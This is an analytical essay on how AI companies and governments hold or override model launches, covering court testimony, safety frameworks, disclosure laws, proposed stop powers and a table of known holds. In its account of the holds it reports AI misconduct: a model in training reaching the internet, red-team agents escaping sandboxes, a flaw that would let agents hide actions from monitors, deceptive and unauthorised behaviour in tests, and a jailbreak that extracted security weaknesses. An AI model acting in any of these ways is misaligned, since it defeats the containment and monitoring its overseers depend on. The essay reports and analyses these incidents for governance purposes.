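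The jury in *Musk v. Altman* heard about a different model, GPT-4 Turbo. Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI and now runs a competitor, claimed that Altman and OpenAI's president had abandoned its charitable mission to enrich insiders. His lawyers contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review and had falsely told others that it didn't need one, according to Piedmont Exedra, which reported from the courtroom. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified under oath about what was probably the same episode. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to bypass the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

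David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, testified that a board cannot accept a skipped review even if the model turns out to be safe. Musk's side was paying him $1,500 an hour, and he assumed that its lawyers would prove their facts. His point holds anyway, because if a company excuses every skipped review that ends well, its staff will treat reviews as optional until a release goes badly.

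OpenAI argued that Musk sued mainly to undermine a top competitor of his own AI company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. The jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*) because Musk had sued after the statute of limitations expired (interview with OpenAI's trial lawyer, The American Lawyer, 2026). The verdict therefore doesn't establish whether Altman misled Murati.

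In both episodes, the board was allegedly bypassed without anyone needing the authority to overrule it. They could go ahead anyway, or say that somebody else had granted an exemption. An exemption has the same effect as an override, so the person who grants it should have to sign it. Murati could then have asked for the lawyers' document instead of relying on Altman's word. If two companies share a board, the rule should also require signatures from both. Otherwise, either company could decide alone that the board's approval isn't needed.

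Executives may prefer not to sign, because a written override can become evidence in a lawsuit. Spoken assurances can end up in court too, as Altman's did, and then the outcome may depend on whom the jury believes. A signature rule also makes violations easier to report. OpenAI lets any employee raise a suspected breach of its Preparedness Framework, and an employee can check for a missing signature without judging whether the model was dangerous.

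### Clauses that relax the rule itself

A company can also get past a hold by lowering the standard that led to it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allows this under the heading "Marginal risk". If a rival releases a model with "High" or "Critical" capability and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done and judge that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support that claim.

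The reasoning is that safeguards on one model do less good when an attacker can use another. Suppose a rival's model answers half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's answers 1%. If the two fail independently, an attacker who tries both gets help 50.5% of the time. If OpenAI relaxes its safeguards until its model answers 10%, the figure rises to 55%, an increase of 4.5 percentage points. Without the rival, the same change would add 9 points. The clause sets no number for a "meaningful" increase, so OpenAI would have to decide whether 4.5 points counts.

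Staying more protective than the rival is a weak limit, because almost any safeguard would meet it if the rival had none. The public acknowledgment is more useful, though OpenAI doesn't promise to make it before the launch. But the Safety Advisory Group already considers the "baseline risk from other deployments" when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient in ordinary launch reviews. A rival's release could therefore lead the group to judge a single model less strictly without OpenAI ever invoking the clause or telling the public.

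The blog post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* more broadly criticizes the framework for generally not specifying how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work, so it "isn't much of a commitment". This matters for the clause because outsiders can't measure how far a company has moved from a level it never specified. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* points out that the update followed reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews. Johannes Heidecke, who led the company's preparedness work, replied that automation had helped it find "a good balance". The clause may change in OpenAI's pending rewrite of the framework.

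OpenAI's underlying complaint is fair. In late 2026, it argued that common standards would keep more careful companies from being put at a competitive disadvantage. As an example, it cited its own pause in training, a decision that set it back and that it made without knowing whether other developers followed comparable standards.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy had a similar clause. It allowed the company to lower its safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. If it did so, it promised to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026 Anthropic went further and dropped its pledge to pause whenever its safeguards weren't ready. According to Time, it committed to delay development only if it believed both that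 it led the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

Anthropic's reason was that a careful developer that stops alone lets the least careful ones set the pace and loses the chance to do safety research on the most capable models. In the same Time article, Chris Painter of METR worried that without firm thresholds, the danger could rise gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new condition also depends on a company's lead over its competitors. When several companies are close together, none may consider itself far enough ahead to stop, however dangerous its own model is.

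I find Anthropic's argument fairly strong when applied to a long halt to training, which could make a company lose its place at the frontier, but much weaker when applied to a hold of a few weeks on one release. Anthropic did at least announce the change as a new policy, which is more honest than keeping the pledge and quietly ignoring it.

Rule changes need some link to the override procedure, or they will become a substitute for it. For its newer Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI promises to publish its justifications for material updates within 30 days. A company with that rule could lower a standard on Monday, launch the model on Tuesday and explain itself a month later. One sentence would prevent this:

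> If the company changes a rule while a model is under review or on hold, the old rule still applies to that model unless the company completes an override record.

### A sample override record

This record is for Harrow, the fictional company whose chief executive overrode its safety committee nine days into a 14-day test.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hold | The safety committee stopped the public release of Harrow's new model on Friday 27 February, by 4 votes to 1 |
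| Release condition | Outside testers attack the safeguards for 14 days, starting on Monday 2 March, and get no biology answers |
| Who is overriding | The chief executive. The board can reverse the decision before the launch |
| Ground | New evidence that the danger is smaller than the committee believed |
| Evidence for | The testers have had no biology answers in nine days. A competitor released a similar model this morning, so attackers may already have another source of help |
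| Evidence against | Yesterday the testers began a new attack that spreads one question over several conversations. They haven't finished it. Nobody at Harrow has tested the competitor's safeguards |
| Harm if this is wrong | Someone without training gets help planning dangerous laboratory work |
| Why the risk is acceptable | "The safeguards have survived every attack the testers have completed. We will also block all biology questions until the test ends." |
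| What the override gains | About five days |
| Dissent, from the committee's chair | "The unfinished attack is the one most likely to work. The block on biology questions is new, and nobody has tested it. If the competitor's model is unsafe, ours could give an attacker a second chance. I would wait the five days." |
| Who receives this record | The committee, the full board and the testers, on Tuesday 10 March at 17:00 |
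| Earliest launch | Wednesday 11 March at 17:00 |
| When the override lapses | Monday 16 March at 17:00, or immediately if the testers get a biology answer. Harrow then withdraws the model unless it has met the release condition |
| Signature | Chief executive, Tuesday 10 March, 16:30 |

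## What the law makes companies disclose, and when governments can stop a model

Harrow would not have to publish that override record. California, New York and the European Union all require frontier developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, but none requires a company to announce that an executive overruled its safety staff. Whether an official could have stopped the launch depends on powers that governments have only recently acquired or that are still only proposed.

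### Disclosure in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must each publish a safety framework and follow it.

Among other things, the framework must describe how the company reviews risk assessments and safeguards when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must also describe the internal governance that makes sure staff follow the framework. The company needn't name the person who decides whether to go ahead, so OpenAI's phrase "may be approved", which doesn't say who approves, probably meets the requirement.

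SB 53 doesn't require companies to report holds or overrides. When a large developer releases a model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and of any role outside evaluators had in them, but this requirement doesn't apply to a model it holds back.

The duty to follow the framework is more useful because it can make an override illegal. Suppose Harrow's framework promised that no model would be released until the testers had finished. Its chief executive would have broken state law by launching five days early. If the framework instead let the chief executive accept any remaining risk, the same launch would have been lawful. A company therefore has a reason to keep its firmest promises out of the framework, since the state can enforce them there.

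thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accuses Anthropic of doing something like this, with one framework written for SB 53 and its Responsible Scaling Policy kept as the real one. OpenAI also has two frameworks. There can be an innocent reason for the split, since a company that is still learning may not want to risk a fine over every experiment in its own policy. Still, anyone judging a promise to hold a launch should check which of the two documents contains it.

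Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, and faster if somebody's life is in imminent danger. Such incidents include a loss of control that injures or kills someone, and a model deceiving its developer to escape its controls, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. If a hold prevents an incident, the company has no incident to report.

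SB 53 does more for staff. Developers can't punish employees who assess or manage these risks for reporting a serious danger or a breach of the act to managers or the authorities. An engineer whose job isn't about risk would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. That might have helped at OpenAI, where news of the agents' message board stopped well below senior leadership. But a report made in late May 2026 could have met the quarterly deadline and still reached directors after the July attack.

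The penalty for a breach is at most $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments brought it close to SB 53, and it similarly requires companies to publish a framework and report on new models. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The act has no staff protections of its own.

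The bill that New York's legislature first passed, in June 2025, went further by barring large developers from deploying a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The developer would have made the initial judgment of the risk, but it would have had a legal duty to withhold such a model. The amendments removed that duty.

Illinois has followed the same model. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes the Illinois and New York frameworks as inspired by California's SB 53, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* groups Illinois' SB 315 with the other two as transparency legislation. The details can differ, though, as New York borrowed California's disclosure duties without its protections for staff.

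### The European code asks how the company decided

The safety and security chapter of the EU's code of practice addresses the launch decision most directly. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

Signatories commit to go ahead with developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must take appropriate measures, which can include withholding or withdrawing the model. Their frameworks must assign responsibility for overseeing risks, managing them and checking that the management works. This comes closer to identifying the decision maker than anything in SB 53, although the frameworks need only identify job roles.

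Before release, the company also sends the EU's AI Office a model report. In it, the company has to justify accepting the risks and describe how it decided to proceed, including whether outside evaluators influenced the decision. Harrow would have struggled to write an honest report without mentioning that its chief executive had cut a safety test short. But the code doesn't specifically require companies to report internal objections, and they don't have to file a model report for a launch that never happens. Companies publish only summaries, and only where these help to assess or reduce the risks.

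The code's signs of a healthy risk culture include an annual reminder to staff of the whistleblower policy and a ban on retaliation. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower directive has also protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. Fines under the act can be far larger than California's. A provider that breaches its duties can owe up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million.

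| Question | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU code, safety and security chapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must the company name the decision maker? | No | No | Roles only |
| Must it describe the go or no-go process? | In outline | In outline | Yes, in general and for each model it releases |
| Must it report holds or overrides? | No | No | No, though a model report may reveal an override |
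| Are staff who report protected? | Yes, if they work on these risks | Not by this act | Yes, through the code and the whistleblower directive |
| What can a breach cost? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of turnover or €15 million, under the AI Act |

None of the three requires companies to report how many launches they held. That is odd in California's case, because SB 53 is meant to gather evidence. As Ziosi and colleagues explain, lawmakers may lock in bad rules if they act too early, but they leave the public exposed if they wait. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions in exchange for disclosures that officials can verify. Reporting how many launches they reviewed and how many they stopped would fit that bargain well, and would reveal very little about how their models work.

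### The power that the European Commission has and the one that Washington used

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can require the company to reduce that risk. It can also require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

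The act calls such a measure a "request", but a company that ignores one risks the 3% fine. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the company. If the company offers commitments, the Commission can make them binding. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine. These steps protect companies from a hasty decision, but they take time.

The Commission's power to restrict or recall a model applies to the European market, so a recall order wouldn't end a training run in California or keep an American company's staff from using the model. In its first four months with these powers, the Commission doesn't appear to have made any company restrict or withdraw a model, so nobody knows how quickly it could act in an emergency.

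The US government has already used a law that wasn't written for AI safety to stop two frontier models. On 12 June 2026, it put Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export restrictions. According to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law*, the commerce secretary's letter barred Anthropic from offering the models to foreign nationals, in theory including those it employed. Anthropic cut off access for everyone to be sure it complied.

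The reason was a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Researchers at Amazon had found one that led Fable 5 to reveal security weaknesses. In *AI #173*, thezvi describes the method as little more than asking the model to fix some code, and notes that other companies could get the same results from models already on sale. Officials said Fable could return once Anthropic had fixed the jailbreak. thezvi argued that Anthropic couldn't do this without removing much of the model's coding ability, because a model that repairs a flaw also shows where it was. The models were still offline on the seventh day.

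The order was extremely fast compared with the European procedure, which would matter if the danger were real. But it was badly designed as a hold, because the government published little of its evidence, gave no review date, and set a release condition that may have been impossible to meet. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, told the Wall Street Journal that the information was far more useful to defenders than to attackers. If she is right, the order did some harm to the security it was supposed to protect.

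### The accord that six companies signed at the White House

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of the board. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that it also encourages steps similar to embedding outside evaluators. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, although Trump called it "morally binding".

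A promise to have a board committee does not specify the committee's powers. A company could honour it whether the committee can halt a release or only reads a quarterly summary. Likewise, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its controls even when those controls are weak. The accord is most useful as a chance to create a veto, because whoever drafts the new committee's charter can include a power to stop launches.

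### What OpenAI and Anthropic promised British MPs

Two weeks later, on 13 October, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee questioned executives from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Former OpenAI and Anthropic employees spoke first, explaining the safety concerns that led them to leave, and the committee put their evidence to the companies straight away (UK Parliament, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

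MPs asked OpenAI and Anthropic what they would do if Britain's intelligence agencies or its AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models, warned that a model was dangerous. TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI* reports their answers. Tom Duff Gordon of OpenAI said the company would check the warning immediately and treat it as a top priority. He said that if OpenAI controlled the model, it could pause deployment or training, or decide not to release it. Lord Booth-Smith of Anthropic said Anthropic would withdraw a model if one of the agencies presented convincing evidence that it was unsafe.

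These were serious statements to make to Parliament, but they leave the agencies in the same position as OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group. They can advise, but the company decides whether the evidence is convincing. Both men also pointed out that their companies don't always control a model that somebody else hosts. A company could partly fix this by requiring every host, by contract, to switch a model off on request.

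Duff Gordon cited OpenAI's decision to scrap the release of GPT-6.1 Astra as proof that it takes safety seriously. LBC's *OpenAI 'not racing to the bottom' on AI safety, MPs told* quotes him as saying that the model "didn't refuse enough". The decision is evidence that OpenAI will act on its own findings, but weaker evidence of what it would do if officials found a danger the company had missed.

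AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, said the institute doesn't certify models and can't prevent the release of one it considers dangerous, according to Infobae's *OpenAI y Anthropic le pidieron al Parlamento británico que los regule* (2026). Cat Little, the most senior official at the Cabinet Office, confirmed that the whole system was voluntary for now. A month earlier, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* had found that British regulators couldn't test AI systems before release or block them.

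AISI may not see a model in time to issue a warning. In September, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had reviewed them, as Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reports. The US government can therefore delay the evidence that the two companies' promises depend on.

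At the hearing, Booth-Smith said the rules should be mandatory. Duff Gordon agreed that some should be, starting with incident reporting. The representatives of Google DeepMind and Meta didn't endorse a binding legal framework.

### Three proposals for a power to stop

*Guardrails for growth*, published by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee on 18 November 2026, lists ten gaps, including a lack of powers to restrict or halt deployment. Developers had assured MPs that they wouldn't release unsafe models, but the committee heard that each company sets its own threshold and judges whether its models meet it.

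The committee wants a bill in the next parliamentary session to create a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers and Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*, the regulator could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend services whose risks nobody can control. Ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, AISI would supply the technical evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits.

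I think it is sensible to separate testing from the power to issue orders. Companies may be more open with testers who can't issue orders, and elected ministers have a better claim than engineers to decide how much risk the public should bear. But the separation also creates the problem NASA had, where one body had the knowledge and another had the authority, so the bill would need a rule for how quickly AISI must pass on a warning.

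The larger limit is that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, and do so outside Britain's jurisdiction, as the committee acknowledges. A British regulator could close a service to British users, but it would struggle to pause a training run abroad.

California is better placed, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. On the same day as the British report, Newsom released recommendations from a group of experts he had convened. According to Random Length News, they recommended that the state set baseline standards and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. Companies would need verified procedures for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better AI models.

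A shutdown order is useless if the company can't carry it out, so verifying the procedure in advance may be the more important half of the proposal. A shutdown also can't recall weights that have already been published, and the British committee treats irreversible releases as a separate gap.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the third proposal on 30 November, in an essay aimed mainly at Congress. In June he had asked for the government to have the power to block or pull models that posed unacceptable risks in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control or automated AI research. In November he asked for it to have the power to block "internal frontier training/deployments" as well as releases.

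He also proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a significantly more capable model to improve its successors. A qualified agency could extend the wait. This would be an automatic hold on one use of the model, and nobody would have to find a fault in it first. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, considers that helpful but too short. The estimate comes from the group's own model of AI progress, and Lifland notes that it is very uncertain.

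None of these proposals is law. Until one passes, the strongest outside check on any launch decision in California is probably the attorney general's memorandum with OpenAI, which binds no other company.

### Capture, arbitrary orders and foreign rivals

Many critics of giving governments the power to stop a model distrust the companies that ask for it. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "regulatory capture", which means bending regulation to serve the companies it covers. Reed Albergotti, who reported the dispute for Semafor, thought Anthropic's leaders sincerely believed in the danger (Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*). I find that plausible, but a rule can protect large companies whatever its supporters believe.

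Anthropic's June proposal applied only to developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research, according to The Decoder. A start-up would be exempt, and the first models at risk of a stop order would be those of Anthropic and its largest rivals. The rules could still favor incumbents, because a challenger that grew past the thresholds would face rules its established competitors had helped write and might have fewer lawyers to deal with them.

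Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, sees the regulator as the weak point. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he objects that Amodei writes at length about how to make AI trustworthy but never about how to make the officials who could switch it off trustworthy.

The order against Fable 5 shows that this fear is reasonable. It is also the best argument for a new law, since the government stopped two models without one. Officials who have no proper procedure for stopping a model can still use export controls, which have no written rules on evidence or release conditions for AI. Homeland Security Newswire reaches the same conclusion and calls on Congress to pass a framework.

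Amodei partly anticipates the objection. He wants "a well-defined administrative process" to prevent "arbitrary, secretive judgement calls", and his June essay asked for guarantees against political favouritism, according to InfoCom's *Η Anthropic θέλει κρατικό έλεγχο για AI μοντέλα υψηλού κινδύνου* (2026). Lifland doubts that a process can remove contested judgment, because the science of measuring these risks is too immature. He would give the government the power anyway, since the alternative is to trust companies to weigh the public's safety against their own interests. I agree with him, but mostly for dangers on the scale of mass deaths. For smaller dangers, blocking a competitor's product for political reasons could easily do more harm than the product would.

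Another objection is that stopping a model or pausing development in one country lets another take the lead. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases. A 90-day halt to all American development would use up a quarter to half of that lead. A stop order against one model would reduce it much less, because other American developers could continue. The objection is therefore strong against long national pauses but fairly weak against orders aimed at a particular danger.

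Most of the protection against misuse would have to come from the wording of the power. An invented clause could read:

> The regulator may order a developer to stop training, using or releasing a model if the evidence shows an unacceptable risk of a harm listed in this act. The order names the official responsible and states what the developer must show to end it. The developer receives the evidence with the order, and the public receives a summary within seven days. An emergency order takes effect immediately. It lapses after 21 days unless a court has heard both sides and extended it.

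This order lapses if a deadline is missed, whereas a company's own hold should continue. The regulator controls the timing and has three weeks to bring its evidence to a judge. In June, such an order would have given Anthropic a date on which to argue that no one could meet the condition for bringing Fable back.

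## Counting the holds AI companies have made so far

No law requires AI companies to publish how often they have stopped a launch, so the closest thing to a count is court testimony from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Testifying in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026, he said "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models", according to the trial transcript quoted by Not For Private Gain. He added that many other times the committee asked for information or more data before its final review, which delayed the model. He also said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

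The two requests come close to formal holds, and the rest were informal delays. "Many" presumably means more than two, so counting only formal holds would miss most of the delays the committee caused.

Kolter said the SSC "requested" a delay, although it has the power to require OpenAI to halt a release. He may have been speaking loosely, or the committee may never have needed to give an order because the company agreed each time. The lack of pushback is equally consistent with a committee whose authority everyone accepts and one that asks only for delays the company can tolerate.

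Kolter's number is credible because he gave it under oath, and Not For Private Gain, which criticises OpenAI on most other points, accepts it and rates the company "compliant" on the clause that lets the SSC halt releases. But his answer leaves out which models the committee delayed, when, why and for how long, as well as how many it reviewed. The SSC's authority dates from September 2024, so the testimony covers 20 months at most. If the committee reviewed eight models in that time, it formally delayed 25% of them, and if it reviewed 40, 5%.

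### Fifteen holds on the public record

The table lists publicly known holds from January 2025 to early December 2026. It is probably incomplete, since delays at smaller developers get little coverage. It omits OpenAI's two-day pause of some evaluations in July 2026 because that stopped particular tests, not work on a model. It also omits the 2025 GPT-4o rollback, which replaced one version with another. "Unnamed" means that the company made the decision, but the person or committee responsible is not known.

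| Hold | What it stopped | Trigger | Who decided | Written rule behind it | Length | How it became public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, open-weight model, July 2025 | Release | Unfinished safety tests | Unnamed | None known | About three weeks | Sam Altman's post on X |
| Anthropic, Mythos, February 2026 | General release | Hacking ability | Unnamed | None known | About four months | Company statements |
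| Anthropic, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 2026 | Models already released | A jailbreak | US commerce secretary; Anthropic widened the order to all users | Export controls | At least a week | Users lost access |
| OpenAI, model for long tasks, disclosed July 2026 | Internal use | Failures that tests had missed | Unnamed | None known | Unknown | Company post |
| OpenAI, some work on Astra, August 2026 | Training and internal use | Possible "Critical" hacking ability | Unnamed | Preparedness Framework, in part | Unknown | Company post |
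| OpenAI, reinforcement learning to prepare models for deployment, August 2026 | Training | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Unnamed | Preparedness Framework, in part | Two weeks | Company post |
| OpenAI, largest planned reinforcement learning run, August 2026 | Training | Hugging Face attack and Astra's abilities | Unnamed | Preparedness Framework, in part | At least ten days | Company post |
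| Anthropic, higher-risk training environments, August 2026 | Training | Followed breaches of outside organisations during tests | Unnamed | None known | Several weeks | Company post |
| Meta, Muse, disclosed September 2026 | Release | Safety and security concerns | Unnamed | None known | Unknown | Mark Zuckerberg's public remarks |
| OpenAI, most capable models, September 2026 | Training and internal use | A model in training reached the internet | Unnamed | None known | 11 days | Company report |
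| OpenAI, GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Release | Deception and unauthorised behaviour in tests | Unnamed | None known | Open-ended | *The Wall Street Journal* |
| Google, Gemini 4 Argon, September 2026 | Wider release | Unclear | Unnamed | None known | Unknown | Launch announcement |
| Anthropic, next model, November 2026 | Pretraining | Security and alignment below a new standard | Unnamed | A standard Anthropic had just set | At least six weeks | Stock market filing |
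| Anthropic, new frontier models, disclosed November 2026 | General release | Weak misuse detection | Unnamed | None known | Open-ended | Dario Amodei's essay |
| Anthropic, one frontier model, disclosed November 2026 | Full internal use | Unfinished tests and monitoring | Unnamed | None known | Unknown | Dario Amodei's essay |

### OpenAI's holds, from the open-weight model to GPT-6.1 Astra

In July 2025, Altman wrote on X that OpenAI needed more time for safety tests and a review of high-risk areas before it released an open-weight model. He said the company couldn't take the weights back once they were public. The model had been due the following week and came out on 5 August. A month earlier, he had postponed the same model because of an unexpected research result. That delay doesn't belong in the table because it wasn't for safety.

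This is the only OpenAI release hold in the table from before Kolter's testimony, so at least one of the committee's two formal requests is missing. The public either never heard about that delay or heard a different explanation for it.

The next release hold came more than a year later. In between, OpenAI's holds were mostly on training and internal use. In July 2026, it disclosed that it had suspended staff access to a model built for long tasks. It also paused some of Astra's training and evaluation as the model approached "Critical" ability in cybersecurity. Not For Private Gain cites that pause as a sign that the Preparedness Framework still has force. For two weeks, OpenAI also paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

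OpenAI's framework requires a halt only for a model that has reached "Critical", and OpenAI didn't give Astra that rating until 1 September. When it stopped work in August, it was acting earlier than its own rule clearly required, as a careful company should when it can't rule out a danger. Not For Private Gain has a point, but the rule doesn't fully explain the August halt.

OpenAI's 11-day pause in September is better documented than any of these. On 20 September, a model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI stopped training its most capable models and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents escaped, moved between systems and reached the live internet, partly through previously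 unknown software flaws. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that one flaw was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites rely on. OpenAI fixed the weaknesses and restarted reinforcement learning and internal use on 1 October.

The pause led to repairs that other companies could also use. However, OpenAI decided for itself when the work was good enough, and it announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. It claimed only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity" from its monitors. This does not rule out routes that are hard to exploit or easy to spot.

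A day before that announcement, METR and Redwood Research published flaws they had found in a separate pilot review of OpenAI's internal systems. One flaw would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that the two organisations hadn't verified the fixes.

GPT-6.1 Astra is the clearest case of OpenAI holding back a finished product. The release was planned for October and was still on hold in mid-November. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* attributes the halt to safety concerns from OpenAI's own researchers, but does not report who made the decision or whether anyone at the company argued for launching.

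### What Anthropic delayed in November

News reports disagree about what Anthropic's latest delay applies to. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, describes a six-week pause in the model's release to build safeguards. An Associated Press report published by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, describes a delay in training.

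The Associated Press is right. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's essay, in which he writes that Anthropic "delayed the pretraining of our next model by at least six weeks". Pretraining of the new model, the initial stage in which it learns from enormous amounts of text, was due to start in November. It will now start in January, or later if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then.

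The mistake is understandable because Johnson quotes the same essay's account of two other holds. Anthropic paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, which detect dangerous requests, didn't meet the standard it wanted for more capable models. It also limited its staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. The passage doesn't name that model or date the delay, so the delay could overlap with an earlier hold in the table.

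The release pause can't have covered every model. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* notes that the company had kept releasing models in recent months. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical blog post, dates two of them, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, to 9 November, three weeks before the essay. Either the pause began after 9 November or Anthropic doesn't treat an update to an existing model as a new frontier model.

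The pretraining delay was already public when the essay appeared. On 26 October, Anthropic disclosed in its filing for a stock market listing that it had put off pretraining a new base model for more than a month, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). The stated aim was to protect the model's weights and other intellectual property from theft. The timing and reason match the essay closely enough that the table counts the two accounts as one delay, although Amodei added better alignment as a second aim. He also wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the delay.

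Anthropic's published policy doesn't seem to have required the delay. In the passage, Amodei writes that Anthropic "recently decided" to require a higher standard before training the next generation of models. He doesn't cite the narrow condition for delays that the company adopted in February. The delay is therefore some evidence against the view that the weaker policy would end voluntary pauses.

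It is harder to establish how much the delay set Anthropic back. Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside the company saw the original November date or will see the new run begin. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one generation of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that somebody inside would blow the whistle on a fake pause after such a public announcement. That is plausible for an outright lie, but less so if Anthropic presented an existing gap in its schedule as a pause, which staff might not consider worth reporting.

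Even Tech Trenches accepts that Anthropic moved something in its schedule, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. Scripps News reports that the company is using the six weeks to move technical staff onto safety, security and alignment, and to set up new computing systems that better protect the model weights. Both would take money and effort even if the original date was not firm.

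Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A recent METR estimate partly supports him. According to WPXI, METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data, interviewed its staff, and concluded that the company was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that rate, a complete six-week stop would give up about as much progress as a twelve-week stop a year earlier. But Anthropic stopped only pretraining, and it could keep improving its existing models.

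The table does not count the 14 days that Anthropic will wait before using a new frontier model for research on making later models more capable. Alignment, security and safety work is exempt, and Tech Trenches dismisses the wait because Anthropic itself decides which research is exempt. The wait applies automatically, so counting it as a hold would raise Anthropic's total with every new frontier model, whether or not anyone had found a problem.

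### Cases that are hard to classify

In June, the government required Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for foreign nationals. Anthropic extended the suspension to all users, which the government had not required. Both therefore count as deciders, but the suspension is very weak evidence of Anthropic's willingness to stop.

The earlier hold on Mythos is better evidence because it was Anthropic's own choice. In an October post on X that Tech Trenches quotes, Amodei wrote that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. He thought it had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If he is right, this hold set its developer back more than any other in the table. But he is estimating his own company's loss, and outsiders can't easily check what a rival would have done in those months.

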